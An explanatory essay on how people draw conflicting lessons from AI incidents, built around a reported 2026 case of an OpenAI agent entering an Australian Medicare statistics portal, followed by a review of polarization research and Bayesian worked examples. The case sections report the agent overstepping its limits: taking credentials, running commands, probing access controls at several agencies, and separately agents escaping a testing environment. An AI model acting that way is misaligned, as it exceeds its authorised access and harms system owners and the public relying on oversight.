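# Why people draw opposite lessons from the same AI incident

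## What goes into a lesson drawn from an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm, or to something that could easily have become harm. One example is a medical chatbot recommending a dangerous dose to a patient, who then takes it. Another is a driverless car braking inches from a pedestrian. The second example is also a near miss, which is an event that could have caused serious harm but, thanks to safeguards or luck, did not. Public databases of AI incidents define these terms somewhat differently.

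People look into incidents mostly to draw a lesson, meaning a general claim or recommendation based on one incident, such as "driverless cars need a second sensor" or "the regulator should test these models first". Drawing a lesson takes a large inference, because the incident happened once, to one system, and the lesson is about other systems or about next time. Supporters and critics of AI often draw opposite lessons from the same facts, and each side becomes more confident in what it already thought.

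People draw opposite lessons partly because any incident has many causes. For the car, they might include a dirty sensor, a badly lit crossing, a rushed test schedule and the law that let the car onto the road. A causal story is an account that uses some of these causes to explain the event. Which ones a person picks may depend on a prior commitment, which is a belief, loyalty or interest they held before the incident. A company with a product to sell has one, and so do a minister with a bill to pass and a researcher who has spent ten years warning about this kind of incident. A prior commitment is not necessarily a bias, since many people hold their earlier beliefs for good reasons.

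### The agent in the Medicare portal

Later sections return repeatedly to a case that began on 18 June 2026, when an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, entered non-public parts of an Australian government website. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps on its own, in this case by searching the internet. The website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, a federal agency, runs it.

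According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a digest of press reports and OpenAI's own account, the agent's task was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI had not asked it to test anyone's security. The agent had trouble finding the figures and took actions that OpenAI says it had not authorised. It was an experimental model for internal use, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

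Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, fix most of the dates. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in Canberra time:

- **19 June, 4 to 5 a.m.** The agent enters the portal, after failing to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In universal time it was still 18 June, which is why both dates circulate.
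- **12 August, at the latest.** OpenAI's security team records the event during a review of past training and test runs.
- **10 September.** OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
- **11 September.** Staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox. They confirm the weakness in the portal on 15 September.
- **19 September.** Nine days after the email, the news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials.
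- **24 September.** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, speaking in New York, makes the incident public.

OpenAI's description of what the agent reached changed within three weeks. In its September email, the company said it had found "no evidence" of access to patient records, personal information or credentials (passwords and keys). Its public account at the end of the month, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, says the agent retrieved credentials, as well as internal files and aggregate statistics, and also ran commands and wrote files. In both versions, OpenAI says the agent did not access individual records. Albanese has said the same, but no independent party had confirmed this as of early October.

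Besides the portal, OpenAI's account covered the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian health department and the Institute of Health and Welfare, where it says attempts to get past access controls failed. On 2 October, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) added one more agency.

Whether the Medicare case was a near miss is already a matter of opinion. It was one if the agent could have gone on from a statistics server to patient files. If the server held nothing more sensitive than what the agent took, very little could have happened, and the term overstates the danger.

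### What people took from it

The first dispute was over whether to call the incident a hack. On the day it became public, CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) described it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Albanese said the agent had met repeated refusals and "didn't accept no for an answer". A day later, the journalist Alexander Martin reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (2026) that archived copies of the site suggested its operators had set up the portal to admit visitors without a login, so the agent may have had no barrier to get around. He quoted Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who thought it unclear that this was a hack in the normal sense and could not see why "an AI agent reading a website" was getting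 so much attention.

That reading was stronger on 25 September than it is now. Three days later, OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which it conceded that its models had accessed government sites in ways "they were not authorised to". The archive evidence does not address the commands or credentials that OpenAI later described, and a company has little reason to invent such details against itself. On 29 September, the news site that had carried the doubts reported that the agents "broke into" the portal (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). The two accounts are compatible, though, because an agent can misuse a carelessly configured site.

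Some people drew a lesson about the model. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, analyzed agent activity that it linked to OpenAI and found that agents doing routine data-collection jobs in May and June had used real attack techniques on other websites. If the Medicare event was part of the same activity, the problem is how such agents behave when they get stuck, and the state of one portal matters much less. OpenAI told Alexander Martin that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating, but nobody has established whether the Medicare event was part of it. Jeffrey Bleich, a special envoy for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told a parliamentary inquiry that recent incidents had shown some AI risks to be "no longer theoretical".

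The same hearing, on 6 October, produced the widest agreement of the affair, which was about disclosure. Albanese had already complained that OpenAI took "way too long" and had called the manner of the notice unacceptable (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). The inquiry's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, and that it had learned to inform people even with partial information (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome a law that made reporting mandatory. This lesson is easy to share because anyone who accepts the dates in the timeline can accept it, whatever they think the agent did in the portal.

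Kwon also said that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and that Australian organisations should spend more on protecting their websites, because the next agent might belong to someone with bad intentions. This advice is sensible, but it is also what one would expect from the company whose agent got in, since it shifts part of the explanation to whoever left the website poorly protected. Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written to it.

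The government's own review can be read in two ways. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led it, with help from Services Australia and other bodies. On 10 November ministers released its 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but withheld the full text, which PM&C has since published. At the press conference the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the review made clear that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections". PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* partly supports him. Its summary describes the procedures for malicious cyber activity as well designed and tested, but adds in the same sentence that they are not designed for novel incidents of this kind. Marles took his lesson from the first half of that sentence, and a critic of the government could just as accurately quote the second.

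Other people looked to the law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose penalties. It quotes the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, as saying that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". One recommendation is to explore a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Toby Walsh wants to go further by making the people in charge criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to hurt. It also relays a Guardian report that OpenAI will face no criminal penalties over the Medicare incident. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the incident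 would have broken the proposed laws. The government plans to bring its bill to parliament in 2027.

Prins Ralson is chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers. Ralson's lesson was that laws work only when capable technology professionals put them into practice, and that the plan did not specify where those people were. This lesson clearly suits the society's members. It may also be right, since somebody has to test the models and investigate the incidents. If a lesson fits someone's prior commitments, that is only a reason to check it.

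### Five judgements

Each of these lessons rests on several judgements, and it helps to pull them apart:

1. What happened?
2. What caused it?
3. What could people have foreseen?
4. Were the decisions bad, or only the result?
5. What does the event show about other systems?

Readers can disagree on any of the five judgements, and a dispute that seems to be about the last may be about the first. Ciaran Martin's impatience with the affair is reasonable if the agent read an open website, but much less so if it took credentials. The following sections approach the judgements as someone drawing or checking a lesson would. They begin with that person's earlier views and how much a single case can prove, then cover causes, foresight and decisions.

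The agent's activity logs would settle much of the first judgement, but as of early October neither OpenAI nor the government had released them. Meanwhile, the government's account is becoming the accepted one. The entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, follows it in describing the agent as "reportedly" bypassing repeated access blocks, though the archive evidence casts doubt on whether there were any blocks to bypass.

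Even if the logs were released and everyone accepted them, people could still disagree about the cause of the June event. The model kept going when it could not find its figures. OpenAI had let an experimental model onto the internet without the usual safeguards. The portal, if the archive evidence holds, was open to anyone. The event probably would not have happened if any one of these had been different, so people cannot identify "the" cause from the facts alone.

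Whoever writes an inquiry's instructions can make that choice before the inquiry starts. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, published on the day of the public announcement, already described the event as "mis-aligned activity" by a non-public model, meaning that an AI system did what its users did not intend. It then listed five matters for recommendations: reporting rules, coordination between agencies, the duties of AI firms, the adequacy of the law, and the security of government networks. The list does not include why the model behaved as it did or OpenAI's decision to run it that way. The government had mostly asked what it should do next, so the 18 recommendations are mostly about that.

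How foreseeable the breach was depends a lot on when the warnings came. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported that in June 2024, two years before the breach, the national auditor had found Services Australia unprepared for a significant cyber incident. That finding counts against the agency, though it concerns the agency's handling of incidents more than the portal itself. Two other warnings came only after the breach. The first was a notice from the country's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, which cautioned that AI agents may find shortcuts or loopholes, after an assistant had tampered with a gym's booking system to get its user into a class. The notice, ASD (2026), is dated 11 August, about seven weeks after the agent entered the portal, although it refers to earlier guidance. The second was a much bigger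 incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI's position is weaker on its decisions in August and September, which it could still have made differently. By 12 August the company knew about the portal and had already been through the uproar over Hugging Face. In early September, Reuters reported a separate incident in Germany that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks. OpenAI then said publicly that it and others needed to be more transparent about unintended behaviour by AI, a statement carried in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Services Australia still had to wait some days for its email. Kwon's reason for the delay was that the company wanted to get its facts straight first. That is an ordinary and respectable reason, but after four weeks of checking,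 the company still got the credentials wrong in its email.

Services Australia made decisions too. It checked its tip-off inbox once a day and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email arrived. Almost nobody has publicly drawn a lesson from that, perhaps because the harm was so small. A reader who excuses either delay because no patient lost any privacy is judging the decision by its result.

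The fifth judgement matters most for policy. Albanese called the direct implications minor but said that "in other areas there might be more serious implications". The review likewise places the event's significance in what it revealed about the country's preparedness, more than in any damage done. Both statements treat one morning's incident on a statistics server as a sample of something larger, and there is some support for that. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. Critics will quote that number, and defenders of the company can answer that it is tiny compared with the billions of runs OpenAI's review covered. Neither figure gives a rate, because the count of billions does not separate out the runs that could not reach the open internet and so could not have broken into anything.

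## Checking whether earlier views fixed the lesson

Several of the lessons from the Medicare breach suited the people who drew them, so those people may have had their lessons ready before the breach happened. Psychologists have tested suspicions of this kind since the 1970s, mostly on topics other than AI, by looking for two effects. Biased assimilation means judging evidence that fits one's view as stronger than equally good evidence against it. Belief polarization means that two people with opposing views both grow more confident after seeing the same evidence. Many experiments have found biased assimilation, but belief polarization is harder to find than its fame suggests, and whether it follows AI incidents is still an open question.

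### Breakdowns that ended safely

The experiments closest to an AI incident concern nuclear technology. In *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, the psychologist Scott Plous (1991) looked at what people conclude when a dangerous system fails and no catastrophe follows. In one of his three studies, he sorted participants by whether they thought nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, made the United States safer or less safe. Everyone then read the same article about a real false alarm that had put the country on a higher state of readiness for war with the Soviet Union. Officials realised the mistake, and the crisis ended after three minutes.

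The article could reasonably push a reader either way, since the warning system had malfunctioned but had not led to war. Benoît and Dubra (2019) recount in *Apparent Bias* that people who had thought deterrence safe came away thinking it safer, while people who had thought it unsafe came away thinking it more dangerous. Supporters' comments tended to focus on the safeguards that had worked, and opponents' comments on the breakdown. Plous also asked participants which of the two mattered more. Those who chose the safeguards had moved towards thinking deterrence safe, and those who chose the breakdown had moved the other way.

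Most of these participants had already heard of the false alarm, so some may just have been repeating an opinion they held about it. But the two sides also moved apart in a version with near misses that were new to them. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes the same pattern for nuclear power. Supporters and opponents read about a real breakdown that staff had safely contained, and those with the strongest convictions moved furthest apart.

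*A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, an earlier draft by Benoît and Dubra (2016), adds that opponents of nuclear energy tended to think the 1986 Chernobyl disaster was relevant to the United States, while supporters tended to think it was not. Plous took this to mean that people decide what is relevant so as to protect their view. People may also have become opponents because they found Chernobyl relevant, and a correlation measured once cannot show which came first.

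The Medicare breach would fit easily into one of these studies. A supporter of AI can point out that, by OpenAI's account, the agent opened no individual records, and a critic can point out that it got in at all. Both statements can be true. The two readers disagree about which fact is the better guide to the next incident, and their disagreement may predate the breach. Neither is necessarily reasoning badly, because earlier views can legitimately affect what a new fact means to someone (the next section explains when).

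### The death penalty experiment

The nuclear studies build on a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, which people still cite most often. They recruited 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented. One found that the death penalty deters crime and the other found that it does not. After each summary, the students read further details and criticisms of the study and marked on a scale from −8 to +8 how their belief had changed.

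By the end, supporters reported believing more strongly in deterrence and opponents reported believing in it less. Jern and colleagues replotted the data to show the less-discussed steps in between. After the first study, both groups moved towards whatever that study supported, though each group moved further for a study that supported its view. The groups diverged only after the students had seen both studies. Lord and his colleagues did not report how much individual answers varied, so it is hard to say how seriously to take the smaller movements.

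This matters for incidents because most of them are also mixed evidence. People who learn only that an agent took credentials from a government server will probably think a little worse of such agents, whatever they thought before. If they learn at the same time that no patient lost any privacy, they can weigh the two facts as the students did.

Later experiments with similar designs gave uneven results, several of which Jern and colleagues describe:

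- People who drank no coffee grew more convinced that coffee causes a disease after reading two conflicting studies, but heavy coffee drinkers did not change their minds in either direction.
- On the assassination of John F. Kennedy, people with strong views diverged after reading arguments for the official account and for a conspiracy, and people with weak views did not. A study of eight political issues found the same.
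- In a study of stereotypes about gay people, participants' general attitudes diverged, but their beliefs about the stereotypes themselves did not.

Many of these experiments, including the original, deliberately recruited people with strong opinions. That is a sensible way to look for an effect, but the results are a poor guide to the general public, most of whom had no firm view about AI agents and health statistics in September 2026. The results may apply better to the people who get quoted.

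### Reported change and measured change

The main objection concerns how researchers measured changes in people's views. Lord and his colleagues asked people at the end how their views had changed. Researchers can instead ask for people's views at the start and again at the end, then calculate the difference. Benoît and Dubra name three research teams (Miller and colleagues, Munro and Ditto, and Kuhn and Lao) who found polarization with the first method but not with the second. They also cite a 1999 literature review by Alan Gerber and Donald Green, who judged the evidence for polarization mixed at best.

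Nobody has fully explained the discrepancy. One possibility is that people who have just spent half an hour finding fault with the other side's study feel surer, and say so, although their estimate has not changed. Another is that subtracting the earlier rating from the later one misses real changes, because someone who starts at the top of the scale cannot go higher. If the second explanation is right, some of the original finding would still hold, but probably not all of it, since not everyone starts at the end of the scale.

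Either way, the distinction is useful when reading reactions to an incident. A commentator who writes that the Medicare breach "only confirms" what they have been saying for years is answering the first kind of question, and their confidence may not have risen. Checking whether it did would require something they wrote before June 2026, preferably with a numerical estimate.

Whether people polarize also depends on the topic. Miller and colleagues found polarization on capital punishment but none on affirmative action, where people whose views hardened were offset by people whose views softened. They had no convincing explanation and guessed that their participants knew the arguments about affirmative action less well. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (2022) found similar variation among six energy technologies. Between 170 and 197 people judged arguments about each technology,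 and the researchers fitted a model with one number for how strongly people favour arguments that fit their existing views. In the model, a group that exchanges arguments moves towards moderate views when this number is below one half and polarizes when it is above. The number was clearly below the threshold for gas and biomass and slightly above it for the other four technologies. Those four values are so close to the threshold that small differences between topics could determine whether an experimenter finds polarization.

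Biased assimilation has held up better. *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* (2022) cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools many earlier ones, in which American liberals and conservatives were both likely to interpret information in line with their beliefs. Democrats and Republicans also each thought the other party was more biased than the average person, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that a rival's earlier views fixed the lesson they drew.

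But people can criticise a piece of evidence and still learn from it. In a 1987 experiment by Ziva Kunda, participants read an article claiming that heavy coffee drinking puts women at risk of a disease. When the article called the disease serious, women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than other readers did. Kunda took this as motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. Benoît and Dubra noticed that heavy coffee drinkers in Kunda's data also put their own chance of getting the disease about 30% higher than light drinkers did, whether the article called the disease serious or harmless. They seem to have believed the article about as much in both cases, even though they criticised it when the disease was serious.

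### When opposed groups move together

In three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock tested whether the same evidence drives opposing sides further apart. They randomly assigned people to see different evidence and compared the groups afterwards, so the results did not rely on people's own accounts of how they had changed. They found little sign of backlash, and people on both sides tended to move in the direction of the evidence they saw. Coppock's later book, *Persuasion in Parallel*, extends the argument to many more experiments, in which people typically moved a little, and opponents of a message moved about as much as its supporters.

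In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a well-known apparent exception, in which conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed them. The effect did not appear in a follow-up with a plainer correction and a plainer question. Benoît and Dubra complain that people who cite the first experiment usually leave out the second. Opinions outside the laboratory can also move in parallel. Gerber and Green analysed 36 years of Gallup polls and found that Democrats, Republicans and independents raised and lowered their ratings of presidents together, even though they disagreed about almost every president.

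Two people can change their views in the same direction after an incident and still disagree. Suppose that, before the Medicare breach, one person put the chance of a serious AI breach of a government system within five years at 10% and another put it at 60%, and that the breach raised their estimates to 15% and 65%. They have learned the same thing from it and are still 50 points apart. If each then writes an article about the breach, the articles will probably recommend opposite policies, and a reader could easily mistake this for polarization.

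### Three Mile Island

A real accident allows a rougher test. In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, with no apparent damage to anyone's health. Resources, the magazine of the American research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed more than forty polls from the next ten months. The clearest series comes from the pollster Harris, which had been asking Americans since 1975 whether they favoured building more nuclear plants.

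| When Harris asked | Lead of those in favour over those opposed |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October and November 1979 | opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

The autumn dip came when the presidential Kemeny Commission published its report on the accident. The lead almost vanished, and nine months later it had recovered to only about half its earlier size. It would have stayed about the same if supporters had grown more supportive and opponents more opposed by about the same amount. Overall, the accident moved the country against building plants.

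The accident hardly changed how safe people thought the plants were. A week afterward, 30% of Americans told Harris that nuclear plants were "not so safe", only two points more than in October 1978. The share who called them "very safe" fell five points to 21%, but the share who called them at least somewhat safe rose from 64% to 67%. The remaining share, who gave none of these answers, fell from about 8% to 3%, so some undecided people seem to have made up their minds, some in each direction.

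Resources explained the mild reaction partly as Plous's experiments would suggest. Some people were reassured because the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while others thought that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. This is plausible, but the polls cannot show whether the same supporters grew surer, because Harris questioned a new sample each time. The magazine also saw signs of polarization in attitudes to the antinuclear movement. In a year, the neutral share fell by nine points, the sympathetic share rose by four, and the unsympathetic share rose by half a point. Half a point is well within the error of an ordinary poll, so the evidence for polarization is mostly the rise in sympathisers.

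The wording of a poll question could affect people's answers more than the accident did. Among twelve questions that linked new plants to a statement about safety, opposition varied by 40 percentage points depending on how much assurance the question gave. A poll taken after an AI incident deserves suspicion for the same reason, especially if an interested party wrote the questions.

Other accidents moved opinion by very different amounts. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, polls in the United Kingdom found only a small, temporary shift, according to Jones, Elgueta and Eiser, three psychologists who studied how British supporters of nuclear power reconciled the disaster with their views. Support fell much further in Germany and Japan. In the United States, the slow trend eventually changed opinion more than any single event did. By 1988, two years after Chernobyl, Harris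 found 61% of Americans opposed to nuclear power and 30% in favour.

Trust may explain part of why people read one accident differently. In *Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy*, Levi and Holder (1988) surveyed 289 students at a college near a nuclear plant. Supporters and opponents knew equally many facts about nuclear power, but supporters put more trust in what industry and government officials told them and in those officials' willingness to protect the public. In the Medicare case, the claim that no individual records leaked rests on the word of OpenAI and the government, so whether a reader sees a minor incident or an unresolved one depends largely on whether they trust those two sources.

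Trust also seems easier to lose than to gain. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports a British survey of 396 people about genetically modified food, in which bad events affected trust more than good ones did. Earlier research on nuclear energy had found the same. If trust in AI works this way, a year of uneventful agent runs may not make up for one breach.

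### What people infer from an AI error

No published experiment appears to have given supporters and critics of AI the same incident and measured their beliefs before and after, as Plous did for nuclear technology. Existing studies of AI errors instead examine how far people in general extrapolate from one mistake.

People generalise quite far from a single AI failure. In 2023, Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung published 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants, on failures in public services such as the allocation of benefits. Participants learned that either an algorithm or a human official had made a mistake, then judged how likely another algorithm or official was to fail. They generalised more from the algorithm's mistake than from the official's. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans. In a 2015 study, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons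 and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting errors were less willing to rely on it, even when it had forecast better than a human.

Whether it is a mistake to generalize from one system to another depends on how alike they are. Officials in different agencies differ in training and habits, but two agents running the same OpenAI model are nearly the same system, so a fault in one is good evidence about the other. It is much weaker evidence about a system from another company, and weaker still about AI in general.

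Inferring from one task to another is less reliable. In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 judgements in which people saw how a language model had answered one question and then predicted how it would do on another. People generalised in consistent ways, roughly as they would about another person, but the models did not always fit those expectations. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to trust them with, because they failed on questions that a person with the same strengths would get right. Someone who hears that an agent broke into a statistics portal may therefore assume that it is generally good at hacking, or that it generally disregards rules, and either assumption could be wrong.

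None of these experiments compared people with opposing attitudes to AI. They suggest that an AI failure will lead most people to draw a broad, negative lesson, but they do not show whether enthusiasts are less inclined to draw it or critics more inclined. Until someone tests this, it is safer to treat "each side just saw what it wanted to see" as a guess about the Medicare debate.

### Considering the opposite

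People can at least check their own reading. In 1984 Lord and Lepper, with Elizabeth Preston, repeated the death penalty experiment with new instructions. They asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to stop at each step and consider whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The request to be unbiased did little to stop students favouring the study they agreed with. Among those who considered the opposite result, the bias largely disappeared. A second experiment, on how people test their first impression of someone's personality, gave a similar result.

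The likely reason is that people do not notice when they favour their own side, so telling them to stop gives them nothing to do. Asking about the opposite result gives them a specific task. The doubts about reported change probably apply to this experiment too, and its participants were students reading short summaries, with no job or reputation at stake. But the check takes only a few minutes and does no harm if the lesson is sound.

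When people apply this check to an incident, they can start with the sources. A defender of OpenAI who accepts the company's statement that the agent opened no individual records would presumably also have called the internal review thorough if it had led the company to announce that the agent *had* opened records. If so, the defender is at least being consistent. A critic who believes OpenAI about the stolen credentials but not about the records has a decent reason for the apparent inconsistency, since the first statement embarrasses the company and the second protects it. People can trust the two statements differently and still pass the check, as long as they have a reason they would also accept from the other side.

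The second use is to check the lesson. The Medicare case includes an opposite outcome to compare, because the agent's attempts on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare failed. A critic who thinks the portal breach proves that such agents are dangerous should ask what the failure at the Institute proves. If the answer is "the same thing, because it tried", then the lesson is that these agents try to get past access controls when they are stuck, whether or not they succeed. That claim is narrower and has two cases behind it. A defender who blames the portal's careless configuration has more trouble with the failed attempts, because the configuration may explain why the agent got in but not why it was testing the controls of a site that kept it out.

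The check works best before anyone has seen the agent's logs, when nobody yet knows which answer will suit them. Anyone with a firm lesson from the breach can write down what the logs would have to contain for that lesson to be wrong. Someone who can't think of anything probably didn't get their lesson from the incident. The defender might write that the portal clearly refused the agent and the agent deliberately worked around the refusal, while the critic might write that the page was open and the credentials were in a public file.

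## Working out how far one incident should change a belief

Two people can read about the Medicare breach, reason soundly and still disagree more than they did before, depending on what they already assumed about how incidents happen. Probability theory shows when this can occur and how little a single incident usually proves.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief after new evidence. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 60%, for example, is odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The rule is:

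**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

A person's prior probability, or prior, is the probability they gave the claim before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose two people are judging the claim that OpenAI's agents often try to get past access controls when they are stuck. They agree that a breach like the Medicare one is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so the breach should double each person's odds. The first starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and moves to 2 to 9, or about 18%. The second goes from 60% to 75%. Doubling the odds can't lower a probability, whatever the prior. So if two people move in opposite directions, either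 someone has made a mistake or they are using different likelihood ratios.

A common mistake is to consider only half of the ratio. A critic may correctly say that a reckless agent would break into a portal, but the ratio also depends on how often a well-behaved agent would get in. If the portal was open to anyone, as the archived copies suggest, a well-behaved agent could have entered it too, and getting in is weak evidence of recklessness. Taking the credentials that OpenAI later described is stronger evidence, because a well-behaved agent would be much less likely to do that.

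### When a third factor changes what the evidence means

Jern and colleagues show how two people's likelihood ratios can differ without either reasoning badly. In their simplest example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is ahead. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite. They agree about chess and the position, and differ only on who is playing white.

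To find out when this can happen in general, the researchers used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with an arrow wherever one uncertain thing affects the probability of another. They examined eight networks, each with a hypothesis, some evidence and at most one other factor. They assumed that both people accept the same diagram and the same probabilities along its arrows, and can differ only in their priors about anything that no arrow points to.

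The networks fall into two families. The first has five networks, and in each of them every route from a person's background beliefs to the evidence runs through the hypothesis. For example, a company's safety budget might affect the number of incidents only by affecting whether its agents are safe. Two people may disagree about the budget, but if both knew for certain whether the agents were safe, they would expect the same number of incidents. Their likelihood ratios are therefore equal, so the evidence must shift their beliefs in the same direction.

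In the other three networks, a background belief can bear on the evidence in another way. The third factor might be a separate cause of the evidence, like the choice of chess pieces, or it might affect both the hypothesis and the evidence. Each person then works out the likelihood ratio by averaging over the possibilities, weighted by how probable they think each one is, so one person's ratio can be above 1 and the other's below it.

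In the first family, two people cannot move in opposite directions, whether towards each other or apart, but in the second family they can do either. The proof therefore does not support the common view that it is reasonable for opponents to move towards each other after seeing evidence and biased for them to move apart.

Beliefs can also move apart without specially chosen probabilities. Jern and colleagues filled the three networks in the second family with random probabilities, 20,000 times for each setting, and gave two imaginary people random priors. The two people's beliefs diverged in between 4.8% and 11.7% of trials, depending on the network and how the researchers drew the numbers. The probabilities in real disputes are not random, so this range does not estimate how often sound reasoners diverge in practice.

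The researchers then suggested how participants in the polarization experiments might have been reasoning soundly. For the death penalty study, suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, but thinks that most experts disagree with her and that researchers tend to find what they already believe. She reads one study on each side. She discounts the study against her because biased researchers might have produced it anyway, and with the numbers in the paper her confidence rises to about 88%. Bob, who holds the opposite beliefs, goes from 20% to about 12% sure that the death penalty deters crime. A supporter of AI who thinks journalists are hostile to it, and a critic who thinks journalists repeat company press releases, could end up disagreeing more in the same way.

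Two worldviews have been suggested to explain the results of Plous's study of a safely contained nuclear breakdown. On a "fault-tolerant" view, breakdowns are inevitable and a safe plant contains them. On a "fault-free" view, any breakdown is dangerous and a safe plant hardly has any. News of a contained breakdown therefore fits a safe plant on the first view and an unsafe one on the second.

Jern and colleagues present these explanations only as possibilities. Nobody asked the original participants what they assumed about experts or breakdowns, so the old experiments do not show whether people polarized for good reasons or bad ones. Psychologists had usually taken them as evidence of bad reasons.

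In a more controlled experiment of their own, the researchers recruited 417 people online and showed them a chart of how common four invented diseases were. The diseases were divided into two classes of two. Participants judged which class a patient's disease belonged to, then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, the first result pointed to a common disease in the likelier class and the second to a rare disease in the other class. A sound reasoner would suspect the second result and become surer of the original diagnosis. When the researchers pointed out that the tests could not both be right and asked which one was, 43% of participants became surer, against 22% in a control condition. Without that question, the most common response was to become less sure (40%), although more people became surer than in the control condition.

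In another condition, the results should have made people less sure, and between 52% and 63% of them responded that way. So people's assumptions changed how they read contradictory evidence, roughly as the theory predicts, but many of them got it wrong. The disease was invented, so people had no reason to care which class it belonged to, and loyalty doesn't explain why some became surer.

### A worked example

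Suppose that an AI system is either safe or unsafe, and that a year of use may bring a contained incident, meaning a failure that someone or something stops before it does serious harm. The numbers here are invented, and both readers accept all of them:

| | Fault-tolerant view | Fault-free view |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the system is safe | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of a contained incident if it is safe | 0.6 | 0.1 |
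| Probability of a contained incident if it is unsafe | 0.3 | 0.6 |

On the fault-tolerant view, a safe system has more *contained* incidents than an unsafe one because its safeguards catch failures before they go further, whereas on the fault-free view a safe system rarely fails at all.

Reader A is 90% confident in the fault-tolerant view and Reader B only 10%. Before any incident, A's probability that the system is safe is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. B's is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. Then a contained incident happens. Each reader takes the four combinations of view and safety, and multiplies the probability of each by the probability of the incident under it:

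| Combination | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-tolerant, safe | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048 |
| Fault-tolerant, unsafe | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006 |
| Fault-free, safe | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.018 |
| Fault-free, unsafe | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432 |
| Total | 0.536 | 0.504 |
| Safe combinations ÷ total | 0.434 ÷ 0.536 = **0.81** | 0.066 ÷ 0.504 = **0.13** |

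A's probability has gone from 0.74 to 0.81, and B's from 0.26 to 0.13. This multiplies A's odds by about 1.5 and B's by about 0.43. Neither of them made an error or wanted a particular answer.

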